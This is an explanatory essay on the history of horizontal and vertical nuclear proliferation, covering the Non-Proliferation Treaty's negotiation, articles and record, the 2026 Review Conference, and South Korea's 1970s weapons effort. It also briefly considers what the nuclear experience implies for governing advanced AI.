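# Horizontal and Vertical Nuclear Proliferation: Why New Nuclear States Were Held Back Better Than Existing Arsenals, and What That Implies for AI

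## Two kinds of proliferation and the record of each

Nuclear proliferation takes two forms, and either can occur without the other. In horizontal proliferation, states that had no nuclear weapons acquire them, as China did in 1964 and North Korea in 2006. In vertical proliferation, states that already have nuclear weapons build more of them or more capable ones, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War.

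Governments have tried to restrain both kinds of proliferation, and on a common reading of the record they did much better at limiting the spread to new states. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, makes this case in *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (2023), an essay in the magazine Asterisk. He argues that security guarantees, treaties, export controls, sanctions, military action and norms made getting the bomb harder and riskier and reduced its benefits, and that only nine states have it today. He calls efforts to limit existing arsenals "less successful". Arms control slowed the build-up, but the two superpowers were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended.

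In his essay, Robichaud asks which parts of the nuclear experience apply to artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had suggested that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. If keeping newcomers out is easier than restraining those who already have the technology, that matters to anyone who hopes to limit the number of advanced AI developers or slow a race between the United States and China. But the nuclear claim needs checking first. Judging whether one effort succeeded better than the other requires comparing each outcome with what would have happened without the effort, and people disagree about what would have happened in both cases.

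### What a state needs to build the bomb

Secrecy protected the bomb for only a few years. Robichaud recounts that a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet weapon, and that the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Since then, the harder problem for a would-be nuclear state has been getting the fissile material that every nuclear weapon needs, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither can be mined, so a state has to produce them in expensive industrial plants that are difficult, though not impossible, to hide.

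Enrichment produces the first of these materials. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while the IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but it forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel burns. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel.

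Both activities are hard to control because they have civilian uses. Enrichment supplies fuel for power stations, and some countries reprocess spent fuel to use it again. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) warned that a weapons programme based on plutonium looks, in its earlier stages, almost the same as a peaceful one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most of the world's states renounced the bomb, permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a state can meet all its obligations and still come very close to a weapon. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some of this capacity as a hedge.

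The main check on diversion, the movement of nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, is the IAEA's safeguards system of accounting and inspection. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear materials and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration. They may therefore miss materials or facilities that the state does not declare. In the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but binds only the 140 or so states that have chosen to accept it.

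Fissile material limits how many weapons a state can make, so outside analysts also use it to estimate arsenals that governments keep secret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimates that North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more.

### The spread to new states

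The usual benchmark for success against horizontal proliferation is a remark by John F. Kennedy. When a reporter at *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963 asked whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then pictured a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

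Kennedy said there would be ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks, though later writers tend to quote this as an unconditional forecast. He was arguing for a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve, so he had good reason to describe the alternative darkly.

The analysis behind the remark was more modest. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the remark to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had sent him a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. He also rated how much each country wanted the bomb, and those ratings are far less alarming than the list. In the table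 that Lavoy reproduces, which has no row for South Africa, only China and France are rated "high", and France had already tested. Israel and Egypt are rated moderate to high, and West Germany moderate. Canada could have tested a device within one to two years, sooner than any other country listed except China, but McNamara rated its motivation "very low".

In June 1963, three months after Kennedy spoke, the CIA issued a calmer estimate from the US intelligence agencies. They also counted eight capable states, with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa, but believed that only China had started a weapons programme. They expected Israel to try for a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it. A minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, which many countries could afford, and the agencies concluded that politics and military strategy would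 probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) highlights their overall judgement that there would "not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years.

The estimate of June 1963 is one of the calmer documents of the period. In 1957 the same agencies had thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would obtain the bomb within a decade. Robichaud cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that an overwhelming majority, classified and academic alike, treated further spread as inevitable. He adds that both intelligence analysts and outside experts remained pessimistic, and that after India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to go nuclear.

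Kennedy's forecast was less accurate than McNamara's. Kennedy predicted ten nuclear-armed states by 1970, but there were six. By 1975 there were seven, if we count India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, so Kennedy's figure for that year was two to three times too high. Of the eight states on McNamara's list, four (China, Israel, India and South Africa) built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so by his date of 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. He did not foresee Pakistan or North Korea. The small number of nuclear states is therefore much more surprising when compared with Kennedy's forecast than with McNamara's, which was about half right.

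Nine states have nuclear weapons. A 2015 article in The Conversation gives the dates they entered the group: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union (now Russia) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, Israel in 1966, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Most of these are the dates of first tests, which can come well after a state is able to build a weapon. Lavoy notes that India could have produced an explosive device several years before 1974 had its government ordered a crash programme. Israel's date is the least certain, and Robichaud puts its first bomb in 1967. Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal, and there is no conclusive public evidence that it has ever tested, according to a note to SIPRI's table of nuclear forces (2026).

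Four other states have held nuclear weapons on their territory and given them up. South Africa, the only one that built its own, produced six, then ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and transferred them to Russia during the 1990s. A larger group of states stopped before building a weapon. Sweden ran a covert research programme in the 1950s and 1960s; Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan shelved programmes of their own; and Libya renounced its secret effort in 2003.

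That makes ten states that built the bomb in the six decades after 1945. The article in The Conversation argues that this pace is too slow to be called proliferation, because the word implies rapid spread, and calls horizontal proliferation a bogeyman. This is partly a dispute about the word, which ordinarily covers any new nuclear state. But the argument also challenges the view that controls kept the number low. Canada and Japan have been able to build the bomb for decades and have not done so. If most capable states never much wanted the bomb, the treaties and sanctions had fewer states to hold back than Kennedy's figure suggests. Robichaud partly concedes this. He says there are only nine nuclear states because the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. He thinks the controls helped tip that calculation, but the number of nuclear states doesn't show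 how much they helped.

### The growth of arsenals

States that already had the bomb saw it mainly as a deterrent, which helps explain why they went on building. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with destruction that no attacker would accept. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a nuclear attack to retaliate, which strategists call second-strike capability. Nuclear states protect this capability by putting missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, and in hardened underground silos.

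McNamara turned the idea into a test for the size of the American force. According to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, he held that the force must be able to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China as national societies, even if war began in the worst way planners could reasonably imagine. The required size depends on how much of the force the other side could destroy first, so when one side improves its missiles, the other has a reason to add more. Strategic stability is the condition in which this pressure is absent, because no side gains by striking first or by racing to build more.

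Warhead numbers mostly rose for four decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads worldwide in 1986. Robichaud's figure of 57,000 for the end of the Cold War covers only the United States and the Soviet Union, so the two are not quite comparable. At the start of 2026 the world total was 12,187.

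| | Nuclear weapons since | Usable warheads | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| Israel | 1966 or 1967 | 90 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| **World, start of 2026** | nine states | **9,745** | **12,187** |
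| US and Soviet Union, end of the Cold War | – | – | about 57,000 |
| World, 1986 peak | – | – | about 70,300 |

*The 2026 figures are estimates by Kristensen and colleagues. The last column includes retired warheads that await dismantlement.*

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by 83 per cent since 1986, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that vertical proliferation escaped control. The timing, however, complicates the conclusion that restraint succeeded. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit the reductions to current or recent arms control agreements, although the vast majority took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Any limits the superpowers agreed before 1986 did not prevent the stockpile from reaching its peak that year.

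The world total also obscures a recent rise in usable warheads, because it includes 2,442 warheads that the United States, Russia and France have retired but not yet dismantled. The total is still falling only because retired warheads are being dismantled. According to SIPRI's country figures (2026), it fell by 54 during 2025, while the number of usable warheads rose from 9,614 to 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts this as the ninth annual increase in a row. Of the 131 additional warheads, 91 are Russian and 40 belong to China, India and North Korea. One year's rise is weak evidence on its own, because Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the higher Russian figure partly to new information about the existing arsenal. Still, SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse in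 the coming years, as dismantlement slows and the deployment of new weapons speeds up.

Warhead counts are a rough measure of vertical proliferation. Most nuclear states publish little or nothing about their stockpiles. Britain stopped giving figures in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. Warheads also vary substantially in destructive power, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026). Vertical proliferation covers quality as well as quantity, so a state can grow more dangerous while shrinking its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda apply the term to developments such as hypersonic missiles and missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Kristensen and colleagues reject comparisons between today's totals and those of the 1950s because present forces are vastly more capable.

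American officials once expected the two kinds of proliferation to move together. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, a government committee studied how to stop the spread. Its *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, available from the Office of the Historian, concluded that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, and most countries abstained anyway. That counts against a tight link between the two, although the committee's prediction had no deadline and people still argue for the link. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement on a final document for the third time in a row. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, called the failure a blow to the treaty's central bargain, in which other states forgo the bomb and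 the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

### Terms for the AI cases

Applying this history to AI means looking for a bottleneck comparable to fissile material. In 2023, Robichaud proposed compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and noted that the server clusters involved are large enough to locate and observe. Compute comes from advanced chips, specialised processors that very few companies can manufacture. Training a model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to a user's input. Weights are a computer file, so unlike plutonium they can be copied at almost no cost. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable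 hardware can download, run and alter the model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights, often with much less compute than the original training took.

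## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: rivals agree to limit others

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons would have dealt with horizontal and vertical proliferation together. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the safer ones. No country would have its own bomb, and the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their right to veto punishment for violators. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had.

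The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States, the only country with the bomb, kept its weapons until a later stage. Soviet leaders also expected Western states to dominate the authority, and without the veto they could not have overruled it. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all nuclear weapons first and working out the controls afterwards. The Americans would not give up their monopoly in return for a promise. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Better terms might not have changed this, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and it is doubtful that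 he would have accepted any plan that kept him from getting one.

### From China's test to the treaty

When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the idea of a treaty against further spread was already familiar. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had unanimously backed an Irish proposal for nuclear states to promise not to hand over their weapons and other states to promise not to acquire them. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan to share nuclear weapons within NATO.

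From 1963, the Kennedy administration promoted a version of this Multilateral Force with 25 surface ships, 200 Polaris missiles and crews of mixed nationality. Nobody could fire the missiles without American consent. Supporters hoped that a share in the force would satisfy West Germany, which might otherwise want its own bomb. Soviet leaders saw the force as a step towards a German bomb. The superpowers' first draft treaties, in 1965, differed on this point. The American draft allowed a joint force as long as it did not create an additional independent nuclear power, while the Soviet draft banned giving non-nuclear states any access to the weapons, even through an alliance.

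President Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept the Multilateral Force at the end of 1964, and in the autumn of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators reached a compromise. The treaty would forbid nuclear states to transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the force. It would not address weapons that the United States kept on allied territory under its own control, or consultation within NATO over their use. American bombs therefore stayed in West Germany, and the allies got a new committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, instead of the proposed fleet. The compromise was still contentious at the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, where several states criticised such arrangements and Western European governments defended them as compatible with the letter of the treaty (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*,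 2026).

In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva but left the article on inspections blank. Western European states wanted Euratom, their own nuclear agency, to inspect its members. The Soviet Union regarded this as self-inspection. The final text requires inspection agreements with the IAEA but lets states conclude them as a group. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

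Scholars disagree about why the superpowers stopped sharing nuclear weapons and began working together to prevent their spread. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, trace the change to trouble within the two alliances. They argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. Then France and China showed how difficult a nuclear-armed ally could be. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and China's quarrel with Moscow became an open split.

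The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), argues instead that the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. While American territory was safe, sharing weapons with allies was a low-risk way to strengthen NATO. Once both superpowers were vulnerable, each needed to stabilise Europe and keep control of any decision that could start a nuclear war. Nuti adds that Moscow's main concern was always Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said privately that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

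### The bargain, article by article

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition, although France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991. Israel and Pakistan would also have to disarm to join.

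Article III obliges non-nuclear states, but not nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids every party to export fissile material, or equipment for making it, to non-nuclear states without safeguards, and the supplier states later built their export rules on that clause. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises access to the technology. The United States gave up little by making this promise. The historian Dane Swango found that Washington simply continued the nuclear assistance it was already giving and went on choosing its partners according to its wider interests (reviewed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*).

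Article VI, which contains the promise on disarmament, was not in the superpowers' 1967 drafts. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate "in good faith" on a list of measures, including a ban on all nuclear tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the duty but dropped the list. As adopted, the article commits every party to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets. Argentina, which refused to sign, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* cites the phrase as typical of early complaints that the terms were unfair.

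Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. A member can therefore build the plants that Article IV permits, then withdraw and use them for weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In The Fletcher Forum, Ford describes attempts to discourage withdrawal. In 2008 the United States and South Korea proposed two rules that the treaty does not contain. All states would stop nuclear cooperation with a country that withdraws, and that country would have to eliminate or return the nuclear items it had acquired as a member.

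Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it for a limited time or indefinitely. In New York in 1995, they extended it indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, non-nuclear states received concessions including a more thorough review every five years, a commitment to complete a test ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. By agreeing to the extension, the non-nuclear states gave up their best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

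The zone proposed in the Middle East resolution followed a model that had already worked elsewhere. Article VII preserves the right of any group of states to ban nuclear weapons from their region, and Latin American states had done so in the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, before the global treaty existed. Similar zones now cover the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, with more than 100 member states in all. The zones go further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because members also agree not to let nuclear powers station weapons on their soil. Nuclear powers can promise, in protocols to the zone treaties, not to attack members with nuclear weapons, but they have not all accepted every protocol. Most states in the zones had never tried to build the bomb, so the zones' success is little evidence of how such a ban would restrain a country that wanted the bomb. The proposed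 Middle East zone would have to include Israel, and it has made little progress.

### Willing members and reluctant ones

The treaty text offered every non-nuclear state the same terms, but states differed greatly in how much they gave up by accepting. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, builds a model on this difference. He treats proliferation as a set of local arms races. Each state would prefer to be armed while its rival is not, yet both do better if neither arms than if both do. In the model, a state gains influence *z* over its rival if it alone has the bomb, and pays *c* to build one. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. Leaving aside the problem of cheating, a state joins when

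*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

so the reward and the avoided penalty together must at least match the net value of the bomb. Suppose that value is 2 for one state and 10 for another. A single treaty attractive enough for the second would overpay the first by 8. It is cheaper to write a modest treaty for everyone, make private deals with the states in the middle and punish the few whose price is too high.

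The history roughly fits this pattern. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were among the countries that ratified quickly, and Verdier thinks some would have settled for less than the treaty offered. Sweden had more to give up. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and easily, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. The treaty dealt with that worry by binding both countries. Other states needed separate offers or threats, and the largest group among them already had a superpower's security guarantee. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed.

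Those guarantees helped limit horizontal proliferation, but they somewhat undermined the commitment to disarmament in Article VI. As Gavin and colleagues point out, a superpower that promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons needed a larger arsenal.

Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns what the superpowers did about states unwilling to forgo the bomb. In their account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, and will go without the bomb if they expect their rivals to do the same. A few want it regardless, and if they got it, the others would have less reason to hold back. Somebody therefore has to coerce those few. This is feasible only because they are few, and the rest comply willingly only because they expect the coercion to work. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty therefore can't be fully explained either as a grand bargain that non-nuclear states accepted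 in exchange for technology and eventual disarmament, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else.

The two superpowers also had to limit proliferation together. If the United States had pressed a country to abandon its programme while the Soviet Union offered that country protection, the United States would have borne the burden while the Soviet Union gained a client. Coe and Vaynman call the joint policy collusion because the superpowers agreed on it privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states. They document this collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement. They also assembled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its terms, and report that it supports their theory's predictions. In the cases they cite, the superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed states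 to sign, and withheld help from each other's would-be proliferators.

Nuti accepts the abundant evidence that the superpowers colluded, but thinks the theory makes their collusion look too consistent. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, since West Germany had already signed the treaty and an Indian bomb might be useful against China. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. On Nuti's reading, both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. His examples do not refute the claim that enforcement required both superpowers, but they show that joint enforcement was less dependable than a cartel would suggest. The treaty worked best in Germany, where the Soviet interest was strongest.

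The theory describes a world with two dominant powers, and it is unclear how far it applies today. In 2017 Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the same forum, asked whether the United States could keep bearing the burden of enforcement alone, and whether China would share the Soviet interest in colluding. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued that the renewed arms race among the United States, Russia and China was weakening the tools that had held other states back, while giving those states more reason to want nuclear weapons.

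### Does membership itself hold states back?

The treaty's record appears excellent. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has ever withdrawn and that no state has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Supporters argue that inspections give each member information about the others, which makes cheating riskier and restraint safer. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) cites North Korea as evidence for this view, because inspections exposed its violations and gave other governments grounds to act, although the treaty could not force it to stop.

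But a good record among members proves little if the states that joined were the ones that didn't want the bomb. The second half of the analysis, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, illustrates this problem with three hypothetical kinds of state. The first never wanted the bomb and signs gladly, so the treaty changes nothing. The second wants the bomb but signs under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then keep it from getting one. In the third, one government ratifies and a later one regrets it, but leaving would reveal its intentions. Iran's membership does predate its present rulers, since the Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, nine years before the revolution. All three kinds look the same in the data, and a state that wants the bomb has a strong incentive to pretend it doesn't.

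Earlier studies disagreed on whether treaty members proliferate less. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers have few cases to study, and governments hide their programmes, so a different judgement about when one or two programmes began can change the result.

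To compare similar countries, Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its characteristics. It then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a nearly sixfold difference.

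Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so it cannot account for a leader's private wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, but their tests showed that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but warns that the question may have no definitive statistical answer, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it.

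If Coe and Vaynman are right, comparing members with non-members could also miss some of the treaty system's effect. The superpowers put pressure on both groups, so the system may have restrained some countries that never joined. The comparison could also credit membership with restraint that came from an ally's threats, since some countries signed because of those threats. Coe and Vaynman infer from their theory that the whole system substantially reduced proliferation, a broader claim than Fuhrmann and Lupu's about membership. The evidence makes it likely that the treaty helped.

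### The disarmament promise and the 2026 Review Conference

Non-nuclear states have complained about Article VI since the treaty's first Review Conference in 1975. They complained again at the 2026 conference, which ended without an agreed document, like the two before it. The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute about Iran, a possible new nuclear state. One paragraph of the final draft said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. Chatham House's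 *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the review process.

Article VI affected the content of the draft more than it contributed to the breakdown. The five recognised nuclear states quarrelled openly. The United States criticised China's build-up and called for talks among all five, and China's representative replied that the Americans were trying to shift their own responsibility onto others. Yet Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons or rely on them less. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened, including criticism of arsenal expansion, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor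 to New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals) and a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. Negotiators also removed the statement that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. In place of negotiations, the last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might help with arms control later.

Even if Iran and the United States had reached a compromise, the conference would have produced almost nothing new on disarmament. Elbahtimy recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that earlier clashes also hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over the proposed Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

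Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the nuclear states after the 2026 conference that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their non-proliferation promises if the nuclear states did nothing about disarmament. But the Review Conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final declaration, and the treaty still has 191 parties. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the current position as strong support in words with weak follow-through. For most members, the treaty's main benefit is that their neighbours don't have the bomb, and they would lose that by leaving, whatever the nuclear powers do.

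Dissatisfied states have protested in ways that do them less harm. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some have also resisted new obligations. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out accepting the IAEA's stricter inspections until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. The failure to fulfil Article VI has therefore made it harder to improve the inspections that would show whether a state was trying to build the bomb.

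## South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine: security guarantees and promises

Several of the countries best able to build the bomb never did, although they faced dangerous enemies. The United States had promised to defend many of them, if necessary with nuclear weapons, a policy known as extended deterrence. Such a guarantee makes the bomb less valuable to an ally, because the ally already has some nuclear protection, and makes seeking the bomb riskier, because the protector can threaten to withdraw. In Verdier's model of who joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first effect lowers *z*, what a state gains from the bomb, and the second raises *d*, the penalty for holding out.

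Both effects depend on whether the ally believes the guarantee. An ally that already expects to be abandoned has more reason to want the bomb and less to lose if its protector threatens to leave. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) explains that protectors find it hard to settle such doubts because a very firm commitment may encourage the ally to take risks and drag its protector into a war, while a looser one leaves the ally afraid of being abandoned. He argues that allies therefore judge the commitment mainly by the troops stationed on their soil, rather than by treaty texts and speeches.

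### South Korea: troop withdrawals and a French plant

In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, at his residence. Park wanted the United States to promise automatic retaliation for any similar attack, but President Johnson's envoy refused. South Korea at one point had about 50,000 soldiers fighting on the American side in Vietnam, and its government thought this would keep American troops in Korea. But in 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw one of its two divisions there, about 20,000 of just over 60,000 troops. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew said the rest would leave within five years. The same month, Park's government set up two defence agencies, which were soon studying whether to build a nuclear bomb.

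Lanoszka treats the withdrawal as the decisive cause. The United States kept the same number of nuclear weapons in South Korea throughout, so their presence evidently wasn't enough to reassure Park. This bears on how much of the restraint on front-line allies came from the guarantee and how much from the American forces behind it, a question the historian Hal Brands raised in his review for *Article Review Forum 68*. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) puts more weight on Nixon's opening to China in 1971, which he made without consulting Seoul. The two agencies were already at work by then, which favours Lanoszka's account of how the interest began. But Park authorised a full weapon-design effort only in December 1974, when he had several reasons to doubt the Americans. Few South Korean documents on the programme are available, according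 to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*, so historians rely on oral history interviews and media reports.

The programme, known as Project 890, was small. About fifty people worked on the warhead, and the CIA later reported that "internal squabbling and technical incompetence" had held them back. They also had no plutonium. To get it, South Korea contracted with a French company, Saint-Gobain, for a reprocessing plant and negotiated with Canada for a research reactor. An American official calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran for a year without interruption, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

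The United States discovered the programme in late 1974, a few months after India tested a device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor. The test embarrassed Canada, which now pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a condition of buying a power reactor. South Korea ratified it in April 1975 but kept the French contract. Its acting foreign minister told the Americans that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing (Burr 2017, *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I*).

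The United States used South Korea's need for nuclear power as leverage. The country was industrialising fast, and by the early 1970s it imported more than half its energy. In *Korean Reprocessing*, written in November 1975, the State Department officials Habib and Lord (1975) proposed warning Seoul that if it went ahead with the plant, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, a second American power reactor. They explicitly ruled out cutting off reactor fuel already under contract or threatening the security relationship. The United States also offered help with less sensitive technology. A State Department telegram mentioned factories for making reactor fuel as one possibility if Park cancelled the plant. France had already said it would not object to cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Park ended the French negotiations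 in January 1976 and suspended all of Project 890 that December.

Scholars disagree about whether American officials also threatened to end the alliance. Hayes and colleagues say they did. Lanoszka found no document with an unambiguous threat to do so, and notes that the best-known reports of one rest on interviews given decades later. He gives more credence to a note by the British ambassador in Seoul. According to the note, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, said he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea. Even without an explicit threat to end the alliance, Park could hardly have missed the risk. Habib and Lord wanted Seoul to hear that cancelling the plant was of key importance to the whole relationship.

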